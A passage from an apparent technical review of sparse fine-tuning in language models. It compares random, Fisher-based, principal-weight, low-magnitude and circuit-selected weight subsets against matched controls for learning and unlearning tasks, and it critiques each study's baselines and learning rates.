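The eigenvalues of H measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Each eigenvalue sums contributions from many weights, so a random mask that keeps a share p of the weights shrinks it to about p times its original size. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the highest stable rate grows by a factor of about 1/p. The solution also moves farther from the starting point. Xu and Zhang show that the expected squared distance between them is at least the noise variance times the sum of 1/lambda_i, where the lambda_i are the positive eigenvalues of n times H. This lower bound grows by a factor of about 1/p when the eigenvalues shrink to p times their size. In the example with four weights out of 100, the squared distance rises by a factor of 25, from 0.01 to 0.25.

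The paper's measurements on real models agree with this account. Sparser masks gave a flatter loss (the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was smaller), and training ended farther from the starting point even though fewer weights moved. At low learning rates, accuracy kept improving with more epochs, so those runs had mostly stopped too early.

The theorem is weak at the smallest budgets. For 13 billion weights, 1,000 examples and a budget of 0.001 per cent, its error term exceeds any eigenvalue it could predict. It also applies to plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Since Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, the learning rate in the experiments had to rise mainly because each weight had to move farther. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports a related pattern for language models in which most weights are absent. For a model with 1.92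 billion weights, the best learning rate in its tests was the ordinary rate divided by the share of active weights.

A random control that reuses the learning rate of full fine-tuning is therefore unfairly weak. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They used the same learning rate, 0.0000005, for full training and for every subset. Full training raised the score from 22.65 to 56.41. Training only the 1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher scores raised it to 55.03, while random subsets of the same size averaged 31.07. The pattern in the table suggests that the random subsets needed a learning rate about 100 times higher, so some of the 24-point gap may come from using too low a rate. The experiment shows that high-Fisher weights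 learn much faster at the same learning rate, as expected if moving them changes the output more.

### Random weights against LoRA

Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, used their method, SpaRTA, to train random weights from nearly the whole model. SpaRTA selects each weight with a fixed probability and learns a change for each one selected. It freezes the table that turns words into vectors and fully trains the small output layer that assigns a class. They tested it on base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, using IMDB film reviews and seven language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The budgets for trainable weights were 5 per cent, 0.5 per cent, and 0.037 to 0.05 per cent, the last chosen to give SpaRTA about as many trainable parameters as LoRA.

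On the film reviews, SpaRTA at the smallest budget was never more than 0.2 points behind LoRA, and it was slightly ahead on both Mistral models. Methods can differ little on this task, because training the output layer alone gave between 92.7 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. The GLUE tasks separate the methods better. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, SpaRTA beat LoRA on five of the seven tasks, each time by about a point or less.

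On the base Gemma model, training with the smallest budget often failed. SpaRTA scored 57.8 on RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and 70.3 on MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same). Training the output layer alone gave 60.3 and 70.4, so training the random weights added nothing. LoRA scored 69.0 and 84.5. SpaRTA's learning rate may again have been too low, since the search for the GLUE tasks stopped at 0.001. Full fine-tuning of this model on the film reviews used 0.00001, and dividing that by the budget gives about 0.03, or 30 times that limit.

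Rios and colleagues conclude that the number of trainable parameters matters more than the structure of the method. Their Mistral results fit this, but on Gemma, methods with nearly the same number of trainable parameters differ by 11 and 14 points. Those results don't fit the conclusion unless better tuning would close the gaps.

### Twenty random masks in reinforcement learning

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights for 100 steps on mathematics problems or 150 steps on sorting names alphabetically.

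Nearly all of the 20 random 1 per cent masks matched or beat full training, although any two of them shared almost no weights. The paper's title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can learn as well as the whole. Finding it normally takes repeated pruning. Adewuyi and colleagues propose that, for reinforcement learning, a pretrained model contains so many winning tickets that almost any large enough random draw will yield one.

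Performance stayed close to that of full training down to 0.05 per cent of the weights. It dropped sharply at 0.01 per cent, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger.

The evidence has several limits. Both models are small by current standards. Even 20 successes in 20 draws would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. All runs used the same training seed, so the spread between masks cannot be compared with the spread between runs of full training. Training also collapsed more often with masks than without, and Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the wide spread of scores at small budgets to these collapses. The only other subsets of equal size they tested came from the first or the last layer, and both did worse than a random mask. They did not test masks chosen by magnitude or gradient, so the results cannot show whether such masks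 would learn faster or score higher than random ones.

### The argument from Fisher information

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result with the full Fisher information matrix F, whose diagonal supplies the Fisher score. If delta is the change in the weights in one training step, the resulting shift in the model's output probabilities, measured as a KL divergence, is approximately

`KL = 1/2 * delta^T F delta`

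Reinforcement learning of this kind tends to keep the shift small, because it trains on the model's own recent answers and clips large changes. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that move affects the output. If r directions account for nearly all of the sum of the eigenvalues, a step's effect on the output depends almost entirely on how far it moves along each of those r directions.

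Suppose each direction is spread over many weights. A random subset then contains a fair sample of every direction. If the subset has enough weights, which must be more than r, it can produce the same r numbers by making larger changes to fewer weights. This is the same as the four-weight example, but with r targets instead of one. Many subsets can do this, which would explain why there are many winning tickets.

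The argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that r is small. Adewuyi and colleagues saved the gradient from each of 150 training steps on the smaller model and estimated an effective rank of about 44. But 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions, so this method could not have found a rank in the thousands. Each gradient was also averaged over a batch, which hides differences between individual answers. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. Their proof requires on the order of r log r weights, multiplied by a constant that grows if the directions are unevenly spread. For a rank of 44, r log r is under 200, but performance had already dropped at 49,000 weights.

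The second assumption is that no weight dominates any of the directions. Adewuyi and colleagues call this plausible but difficult to verify. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues on their 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model count against it. Before training, the output's average sensitivity to a weight was 22.19 millionths over all weights, but 4.48 millionths over the 99.95 per cent with the lowest Fisher scores. The remaining 0.05 per cent therefore account for about 80 per cent of the total, and their average is about 1,600 times the overall mean. If every direction were evenly spread across the weights, no weight could be so far above the mean.

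The third assumption is that each step is small enough for the formula to hold. To get the same effect as a step that uses all the weights, a subset with a share p of them needs a step with about 1/p times the squared length. At a budget of 1 per cent, about 99 per cent of that squared length lies outside the r important directions, where movement is supposed to have no effect. The approximation therefore gets worse as the budget shrinks, which may contribute to the collapses. Even where all three assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the subset contains a suitable step, not that gradient descent will find it.

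### Intrinsic dimension

An older idea covers supervised fine-tuning as well. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to find out how many adjustable numbers a task needs. Instead of training all D weights, one trains a short list z of k numbers, and a fixed random matrix P spreads them over the whole model:

`theta = theta_0 + P z`

Here theta_0 is the starting point. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k at which the model reaches a chosen level of performance, usually 90 per cent of what full training achieves. It can be small because the solutions to a task usually form a large set. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line almost certainly crosses a given plane. Similarly, a random k-dimensional subspace can cross the set of solutions if that set has enough dimensions.

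Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this to pretrained language models. With 200 trainable numbers, a RoBERTa model reached 90 per cent of its full performance on MRPC. They also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension, and that it tends to be lower in larger models after the same number of pretraining updates. This fits the finding that OPT-13b tolerates much sparser masks than OPT-125m.

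But a mask is a special kind of subspace. A mask with a budget of k changes only k weights, while each of the k numbers in z changes every weight a little. The 2018 work uses randomly oriented subspaces partly because a subspace aligned with individual weights may intersect the solutions unusually often or unusually rarely, depending on the problem.

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights in ten blocks of 100, and the weights in each block must add up to a target for that block. There are ten conditions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10, and a random 10-dimensional subspace will almost certainly contain a solution. A mask works only if it includes at least one weight from every block. A random mask of ten weights almost never does, while a random mask of 50 does about 96 per cent of the time. A mask of 100 weights all from the same block always fails, although it is twice as large as the 50-weight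 mask.

### Why the success of many subsets does not make all subsets equal

Random masks with millions of weights are so alike in composition that twenty successful draws are strong evidence about typical subsets but almost no evidence about unusual ones, such as those a localizer selects. The first-layer and last-layer subsets did worse than random subsets of the same size, and so did Xu and Zhang's "structured" masks, which select trainable weights along the columns of a matrix. When 0.001 per cent of the weights were trainable, the structured masks averaged 71.47 on OPT-13b, against 75.15 for random masks, with the learning rate tuned for both. Results from the high-Fisher subsets suggest that other choices can be better than random, at least in speed.

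The low overlap between successful masks also does not rule out a small privileged set of weights, although Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that it does. Suppose that 250,000 of a model's 490 million weights accounted for most of what it learned on a task. Each random 1 per cent mask would include about 2,500 of them, and two masks would share only about 25. All 20 masks could then succeed by using different samples of the same privileged set. The concentration that Zhang and colleagues measured makes this plausible. Drawing random masks only from weights with low Fisher scores, and tuning their learning rate, would test it.

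### When random subsets fail

The number of weights needed depends on the model, the data and the training method. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, Xu and Zhang trained OPT-1.3b on either 1,000 examples or the full set of about 27,000. With 1,000 examples, training a random 0.01 per cent of the weights scored 68.8, slightly above the 67.6 of full fine-tuning. With all the examples, training the same share scored 74.5 and full fine-tuning 81.2, because so few weights could not learn everything in the larger data set. Sentiment classification on SST-2 was easier. Even with 67,000 examples, training 0.001 per cent of the weights scored 94.8, against 95.1 for full fine-tuning.

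Reinforcement learning seems to need far fewer trainable numbers than supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes TinyLoRA, a much smaller form of LoRA. With reinforcement learning and 13 trainable numbers, it brought a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training with fewer than 100 numbers barely improved on the original model, even on the training problems. The paper proposes that the model has to absorb much more information in supervised learning because it must learn to reproduce whole example answers. The 13 numbers are not comparable to 13 weights in a mask, because LoRA's corrections alter whole matrices.

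These thresholds affect how informative a random control is. If the parameter budget is so large that almost any subset matches full fine-tuning, a localizer has little room to do better, and a tie with a random subset is weak evidence against it. A tie is more informative at a budget where some subsets fail.

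## Do chosen subsets learn a task better than matched controls?

In the studies below, the advantage of a chosen subset over a random one of the same size ranges from zero to 55 points. The widest gap comes from a study in which full fine-tuning hardly learned the task, and most of the other gaps are two points or less. Researchers chose some of these subsets using scores that are easy to compute from the starting weights, and others using circuits, which take much more work to find.

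### Principal and low-magnitude weights in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning does. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with the models they were trained from. Reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left at most 19 per cent unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were disproportionately small ones, and they included fewer "principal weights" than a random selection would.

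Which weights change during training seems to depend more on the model than on the task. Five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, the Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues then rotated some attention matrices of another model in a way that altered the individual weights but not the model's output. In the rotated layers, the overlap between runs fell to the level of chance. A subset chosen to follow this pattern could therefore train well without any special connection to the task.

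To find the principal weights of a matrix, Zhu and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. They add up only the few strongest patterns. The principal weights are the positions with the largest absolute values in that sum. In this invented example, the matrix on the right keeps only the strongest pattern of the matrix on the left:

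```
2.0  2.0  0.0         2.34  1.45  0.00
2.0  0.0  0.0   -->   1.45  0.89  0.00
0.0  0.0  2.5         0.00  0.00  0.00
```

The largest weight, 2.5, belongs to a weaker pattern and drops to zero. The zero in the middle rises to 0.89 because its row and column are both part of the strongest pattern. The principal weights can therefore include tiny weights and exclude large ones.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, with five masks. The table gives its average score on four sets of problems.

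| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.44 | 58.59 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.82 | 55.44 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.40 | 56.90 |
| Low-magnitude | 58.59% | 56.69 | 57.77 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74.02% | 56.24 | 58.37 |
| Random, same share of each layer as the row above | 74.02% | 55.34 | 56.89 |

Only the combined mask, which contains every weight that is non-principal or low-magnitude, has a random control of the same size. It beats that control by 0.9 points after 320 steps and by 1.5 points after 500. Nearly all of the gap at 500 steps comes from AIME24, where the combined mask scores 40.3 and the random mask 34.7, a difference of fewer than two of the contest's 30 problems. On the other three tests, the two masks score within 0.4 points of each other. Zhu and colleagues report one score per mask at each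 length, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain in another training run.

At a budget this large, the two masks also share most of their weights and differ mainly in which quarter of the model they freeze. The combined mask freezes principal weights that are not small, while the random mask freezes a random quarter.

The low-magnitude mask gives somewhat better evidence that the choice of weights matters. It beat the random mask at both lengths even though it trained fewer weights. The principal and non-principal masks, which are the same size and share no weights, differ by about 1.5 points at both lengths. But without a random 50 per cent mask, we can't tell whether the principal weights are unusually bad to train or the non-principal ones are unusually good.

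Zhu and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence between the outputs of the model being trained and those of the original model. The curve for the combined mask was closest to the curve for full training, and the curve for the principal mask rose slowly. They don't report how much closer the combined mask came than the random one.

Rounding may explain part of the principal mask's poor result. The model stores its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. A stored weight changes only once training has moved it by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of its own size. At the learning rate Zhu and colleagues used, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000001 per update. A weight of 0.001 then needs about four updates in the same direction before its stored value changes, and a weight of 0.02 needs about 61. A weight of 0.6 needs nearly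 2,000, more than the 1,280 updates in a run of 320 steps.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights began to change. A mask with many large weights may therefore simply learn slowly at a low learning rate. As evidence against this, they cite other work in which a finer number format also let many more weights change but did not improve performance. But that work trained all the weights, so changes to the small ones could make up for large ones that did not change.

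### Do large or small weights learn better?

In 2025, Liu and colleagues made the opposite choice with LIFT, a method for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems that selects the principal weights. According to Zhu and colleagues, disturbing these weights sharply reduces a model's ability to reason, so training them may seem a natural way to improve it.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the type of training. They argue that supervised fine-tuning works through the principal weights, while reinforcement learning avoids them because it keeps each change in the model's behaviour small. They support this with a test of PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that trains the strongest patterns of each matrix. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at higher learning rates.

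The type of training cannot be the whole explanation, because GaLLoP uses supervised fine-tuning and favours small weights with large gradients. Choudhary and colleagues, who developed it, compared it with SAFT, which selects weights by gradient size alone, on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. GaLLoP led by roughly 10 points on average, both on the training task and on seven other reasoning tasks. The lead narrowed at the largest budgets, where the two methods select more of the same weights. Across 20 random seeds for Llama 3 8B on one data set, GaLLoP had the higher median and the smaller spread.

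SAFT is a good gradient control because it had the same budget and learning rate, so the 10 points come from taking the weight's size into account. But the main comparison includes neither a random mask nor a mask of the smallest weights, so we can't tell from it what the gradient adds or whether SAFT is better than a random mask. In Choudhary and colleagues' magnitude test, the smallest weights did well without the gradient. They also picked the best of three checkpoints by accuracy on the training task's test set, which tends to inflate the scores on that task.

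One reason LIFT and GaLLoP might both work is that their rules are less opposed than they look. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the non-principal weights make up 50 per cent of the model, and adding the low-magnitude weights raises the share to 74 per cent. The added 24 per cent of the model must be both principal and low-magnitude, so nearly half of the principal weights are also low-magnitude, at least with cut-offs this generous. LIFT and GaLLoP could therefore select some of the same weights, and the failure of the largest weights in Choudhary and colleagues' magnitude test does not imply that principal weights would fail.

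The other reason is that a test of large weights depends heavily on the learning rate and number format. GaLLoP and SAFT trained in bfloat16 at a learning rate of 0.00002. If the magnitude test used the same rate and the software kept no finer copy of the weights, rounding would cancel a typical update to any weight above about 0.008, and the largest weights would never change. That would explain why training them brought no improvement. With a higher learning rate or a finer format, training them might have taught the model the task.

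Settling the question would require training principal, large, small and random weights at the same budget, with both types of training and a learning rate tuned for each mask. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Choudhary and colleagues did this. Their results give some reason to prefer small weights at low learning rates but do not establish a general rule.

### Circuits found before training

A circuit is a small part of a model's network that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers run the model on a normal prompt and an altered one, for example with a different name. They then replace the signal on one connection in one run with the signal from the other. If this changes the output by more than a set threshold, they include the connection in the circuit. Faster methods estimate the same effects from gradients or learn which connections to keep. Because circuits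 are chosen by their effect on behaviour, they might be a better guide for fine-tuning than the size of the weights.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues tested this on the language model Mistral-7B. They treated each MLP matrix, and each attention head's part of an attention matrix, as one component. For each task, they found the circuit in the original model and fine-tuned only its 800 components. They compared this with fine-tuning the full model and with fine-tuning 800 random components in the same ratio of attention to MLP. In each run, they trained the model on a target task, such as arithmetic, together with OpenBookQA, a set of science questions used to represent the abilities the model should keep.

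Training the circuit gave clearly better accuracy on arithmetic than full fine-tuning, but not substantially better than training random components. Chen and colleagues then tried nine sizes, from 500 to 4,000 components. Arithmetic accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for the circuits and from 0.72 to 0.75 for the random sets.

Chen and colleagues report that large enough circuits outperform random sets, with the best results at 3,000 to 3,500 components. Given the reported ranges, the circuits' lead in arithmetic is at most 0.04 at any size. Chen and colleagues also note that circuits this large contain nearly 80 per cent of the components, so training them is close to full fine-tuning. A random set of the same size would include most of the circuit.

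OpenBookQA scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.27 for both circuits and random sets. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 0.25. Neither kind of training left any measurable ability on the benchmark, so these runs can't show whether training a circuit protects other abilities better than training random components.

The number of trainable weights alone could explain why a random set tied with the circuit on arithmetic, even if the circuit had identified the right components. The smallest of these components contains about half a million weights, so 800 of them contain at least 400 million. In the experiments on random masks, far smaller subsets were enough to match full fine-tuning.

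The method used to find the circuit made some difference. Chen and colleagues compared three methods, which gave accuracies of 0.71, 0.73 and 0.74 on arithmetic and 0.84, 0.88 and 0.91 on Gender, a task about choosing the right pronoun for a name. The best method on Gender estimates effects from gradients. Chen and colleagues suggest that circuits found this way suit later training better because training also follows gradients, but the evidence is thin because the same method came second on arithmetic.

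### Do circuits move during training?

Chen and colleagues explain the tie differently. A circuit describes the model before training, but training may bring in other components. Freezing everything outside the old circuit may therefore freeze components that the improved skill would have used.

They measured this movement by finding the circuit again at many points during full fine-tuning and adding up the changes in the effect of every connection. The circuits moved on every task, even when the training data contained only questions the model already answered correctly. Attention components usually moved more than MLP components. On Induction, where the model must continue a pattern from earlier in the text, the distances were 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for the MLPs. On the factual data set FEVER, they were 1.15 and 0.46. Gender was an exception, with 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for the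 MLPs.

Some of this movement may be measurement noise. Chen and colleagues also found circuits from two different samples of the same task, without any training in between. The correlation between the two rankings of attention connections was often below 0.7. Chen and colleagues do not report the distance between two such circuits, which would show how much apparent movement to expect from noise alone.

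Chen and colleagues predicted that locating circuits should help with factual knowledge but not with skills such as Induction. Their reasoning was that circuits for factual knowledge lie largely in the MLPs and should stay in place, while circuits for skills lie mostly in attention and should move. They tested this by unlearning biological knowledge from WMDP and, separately, the Induction skill. In the table, forgetting is one minus the accuracy on the unlearned task.

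| Unlearned task | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The results are in the predicted direction, but the margins are small. The circuit beats random components at forgetting by 2 points on WMDP-Bio and 0.3 points on Induction. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should have a forgetting score of about 0.75, and both restricted methods are already close to that. The biology part of the benchmark has about 1,300 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be chance.

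The best support for Chen and colleagues' account comes from training the model on one task at a time. The difference was larger when they trained it to answer the WMDP-Bio questions without OpenBookQA as a second task. After ten epochs, accuracy was 0.95 with the circuit, at least 10 points higher than with random components or full fine-tuning. When they trained it on Induction in the same way, accuracy was 0.92 with random components, 0.89 with the circuit and 0.88 with full fine-tuning.

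However, these runs were unstable. On Induction, accuracy fell from 0.45 to zero within two epochs under all three methods before recovering. With random components, accuracy was 0.81, 0.67 and 0.92 in the last three epochs. If the WMDP-Bio runs fluctuated as much, a 10-point gap at the final epoch could depend on when training stopped.

This account also doesn't easily explain the result of full fine-tuning. If freezing useful components were the main problem, a run that freezes nothing should do best, but on arithmetic it did worse than both restricted runs. Fewer weights may be easier to optimize, but that is the sparsity claim, and it would hold whether or not circuits move. Circuits also moved more in the restricted runs than in full fine-tuning, although the restricted runs were more accurate, so movement by itself does not seem to harm learning.

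In their most direct test, they fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic and found the circuit in the fine-tuned model. Then they returned to the original weights and trained only that circuit's components. They report a substantial advantage in accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA.

This suggests that some sets of components are better to train than others. It is weaker evidence that circuit movement caused the earlier tie, because the later circuit contains information from a complete training run. The components whose weights changed most during that run would make a good control, since finding a circuit would be unnecessary if they did as well as the later circuit.

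### Predicting the later circuit

A circuit that can be found only after full fine-tuning is of little practical use. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to predict the circuit from a very short trial run. All three also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*.

They begin with an estimate of each unit's current effect on the output. It is the difference between the unit's signals on the normal and the altered prompt, multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that signal. Next, they fine-tune the model for one epoch on 1 per cent of the data, at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate. The resulting small change in the weights, d, shows the direction in which training starts. They then extrapolate K times as far in that direction:

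`predicted effect = current effect + 1/2 * (S(theta) + S(theta + K*d)) * K*d`

S is the rate at which the unit's effect changes as the weights change. The formula averages this rate at the start and at the extrapolated end, then multiplies the average by the distance. Nobody knows in advance how far training will go, so Chen, Zhu and Wang average the result over ten values of K. They use values from 10 to 80 for arithmetic, which the model can hardly do at first, but smaller values work better for tasks it already does well.

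They use the scores in two ways. One version trains only the 20 per cent of individual weights with the highest scores. The other trains LoRA corrections on the matrices and gives more capacity to those with higher scores. The second version freezes no subset of the matrices, so it tests how to distribute capacity, not which weights to leave alone.

Chen, Zhu and Wang compared their method with full fine-tuning, random selection, selection from the original model's circuit, and selection from the model after the trial run. The table gives the accuracy of Mistral-7B on the target tasks.

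| Selection | Logic, single weights | Language, single weights | Arithmetic, single weights | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning or uniform LoRA) | 69.27 | 94.03 | 15.66 | 71.83 |
| Random | 88.31 | 95.03 | 43.77 | 76.41 |
| Original model | 87.49 | 95.52 | 55.83 | 83.52 |
| After the trial run | 92.76 | 96.10 | 87.16 | 99.60 |
| Predicted | 98.51 | 96.31 | 98.79 | 100.00 |

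With single weights, the predicted subset beats the random one by 55 points on arithmetic, 10 on logic and about one on language. With LoRA, the gap on arithmetic is 24 points, while all methods are within 1.4 points of each other on logic and on language. The language scores may be unreliable, because they are exactly 10 points lower in another table in the paper for both versions of the method.

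Selection from the original model also beat random selection on arithmetic, by 12 points with single weights and 7 with LoRA. *Navigating by Old Maps* found a tie with the same model and general type of task. The new experiment had no second task in the loss and selected different units, and either change could explain the different result. On logic, the random subset did slightly better than the one selected from the original model.

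On the arithmetic questions, full fine-tuning scored only 15.66 per cent, while guessing among the seven options would give about 14. It had learned almost nothing, even though some of the wrong options were words or strings of random letters. Chen, Zhu and Wang trained every method for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. A different learning rate might have helped full fine-tuning and the random subset considerably.

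The advantage of the predicted subset increased with difficulty. Chen, Zhu and Wang tried sums with up to seven digits and calculations with up to six steps. Accuracy dropped sharply when they selected the subset using the original model or the trial run, but much less when they used the predicted scores. On the easier tasks, the trial run gave most of the benefit without extrapolation.

The study includes a random control but no magnitude or gradient-based ones. Chen, Zhu and Wang say that the random control preserves the distribution of LoRA ranks, which measure how much capacity each matrix receives, but they don't say whether it preserves the allocation across layers or between attention and MLPs. Some of the predicted subset's lead might therefore come from favouring good layers, which a layer-matched random control would reveal.

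The experiments include no magnitude control and no mask based on the plain gradient. The main comparison includes two localizers that use gradients, WAGLE and Graft, which scored 66 and 24 per cent on arithmetic. Both add other steps to the gradient, so they cannot replace a simple gradient control.

That omission matters because the predicted scores depend mostly on gradient information. Even for the highest-ranked components, the current effect was at least ten times smaller than the extrapolated part of the score, so the ranking comes mostly from the direction of the first training steps rather than from the original circuit. A mask of the weights with the largest gradients, or of those that moved farthest in the trial run, would use much of the same information with less computation. Until someone tests such a mask, the 55 points cannot be credited to the prediction of circuits.

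On four other tasks, Chen, Zhu and Wang also compared the 50 most important components in each predicted circuit with those in the fully fine-tuned model. The overlap was 28 to 36 per cent, compared with 18 to 24 per cent for the original model and 18 to 22 per cent after the trial run. The predictions were closer than either, but they still missed most of the 50 components.

The trial run is harder to reconcile with their explanation. It brought selection no closer to the later circuit on those four tasks, yet on arithmetic it raised accuracy with single weights from 55.83 to 87.16 per cent. This suggests that a subset can learn much better for some other reason, such as larger gradients at the start of training. Because the tasks differ, a better match to the later circuit may still help.

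The comparison with random selection also covers only the target tasks. On general benchmarks, models trained with the predicted scores averaged between 60 and 64 per cent, and those trained with the other localizers averaged between 31 and 62. Chen, Zhu and Wang do not report this average for the random control, so it is unknown whether their selection preserves a model's other abilities better than random selection does.

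## Do located subsets remove knowledge better than random ones?

Removing knowledge is a harder test for a random subset than learning a task. To learn a task, a model only has to give the right answers, and many different changes to its weights achieve that. After unlearning, a model should also not give the old answer when the question is reworded or after a little retraining. Training a random subset could make the model avoid an answer on the training prompts but leave the knowledge in place. In all but the last experiment below, nobody knows where the model stores the knowledge, so the researchers can only compare the effects of changing different subsets.

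### Training the MLPs that look up facts

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) provides the best evidence for localization. It starts from an account of how a model recalls facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. MLPs in the early layers look up facts about the athlete and add them to the residual stream at the position of the name. Attention heads and MLPs in later layers then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. If training changes only the extraction, a differently worded question may still retrieve the sport through a different mechanism. Changing the lookup should keep the sport out of the residual stream.

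Guo and colleagues find the lookup MLPs in two ways. For athletes, they train probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the model's internal signals at one layer. They then select the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rises steeply, which are layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

Probes don't work for CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, because its answers don't fall into a few classes, so Guo and colleagues use path patching instead. This method corrupts the signal on one path through the model and measures how far the model's preference for the right answer drops. The first round finds the components that act directly on the output, which they take to be the extraction mechanism. The second finds the MLPs that affect the output through those components. In Gemma-2-9B, this selects 11 MLPs, which by their count contain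 1.13 billion weights, about an eighth of the model.

Guo and colleagues compare the lookup MLPs with four baselines. Two are random sets with the same budget as the lookup MLPs, one drawn from components of any kind and the other only from MLPs. The other two are larger because they train every MLP or the whole model. They also test Causal Tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching. Both localizers select components by their effect on the final output, so they tend to favour the extraction mechanism.

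This localization selects whole MLPs, so it is a claim about allocation. A layer-matched random control would return the same MLPs. The random-MLP baseline is the most informative here because it fixes the module type and varies only the layers.

### Asking in a different format

The first version of the paper by Guo and colleagues did not yet include the random-MLP baseline. In that version, they trained Gemma-7B to unlearn the sport of all basketball players, or to answer "golf" for them, and trained Gemma-2-9B to replace 16 facts from CounterFact. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model still gave the original answer. Each pair of figures lists the training prompt first and a multiple-choice question second.

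| Weights trained | Unlearn basketball | Basketball to golf | Replace 16 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 / 11.0 | 3.5 / 25.7 | 0 / 29.5 |
| Random components | 95.2 / 82.2 | 1.8 / 83.9 | 0 / 65.1 |
| Causal Tracing | 20.1 / 84.9 | 2.8 / 86.6 | 0 / 48.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 / 76.7 | 0 / 81.5 | 0 / 94.4 |
| All MLPs | 0 / 27.9 | 0 / 36.3 | 0 / 39.0 |
| Whole model | 0 / 19.6 | 0 / 37.6 | 0 / 41.1 |

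The first column is a poor comparison because the random components never unlearned basketball, even on the training prompt. Guo and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00001, for every subset, and it was probably too low for the random one. A model can also succeed at the task by avoiding the word "basketball", because every player in the forget set plays basketball and no player in the retain set does. The lookup MLPs scored 11 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid the answer and had not simply lost the knowledge.

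The evidence from the other two tasks is more convincing. Training random components removed almost all the original answers on the training prompt, but the model still chose those answers in 84 and 65 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. After training the lookup MLPs, it chose them in 26 and 30 per cent, which is close to chance.

The CounterFact results also fit the lookup account in another way. Subsets containing more of the lookup weights generally left the model choosing the original answer less often. Attribution patching selected 9 per cent of these weights, and the model kept choosing the original answer 94 per cent of the time. Causal Tracing selected 36 per cent of them, and the model kept the original answer 48 per cent of the time. A random subset of this size should contain between 10 and 20 per cent of the lookup weights on average, and its result fell between those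 two. The three subsets that contain all the lookup weights had the lowest rates. Six subsets are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is in the predicted direction.

Training the lookup MLPs had about the same side effects as training the random components. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Gemma-7B scored 61.0 after the golf training when only the lookup MLPs could change and 61.1 when only the random components could. It scored about 57 when every MLP or the whole model could change. The smaller subsets did less damage, as expected from the sparsity claim, regardless of which components they contained.

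### Does the advantage over random MLPs survive?

For the second version, Guo and colleagues added randomly chosen MLPs, a third model and a search over learning rates. They also shifted their focus to replacing facts with false ones. One task gave 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, and another changed the sport of every athlete in one discipline to golf. Two more edited facts from CounterFact, one all at once and the other in four batches.

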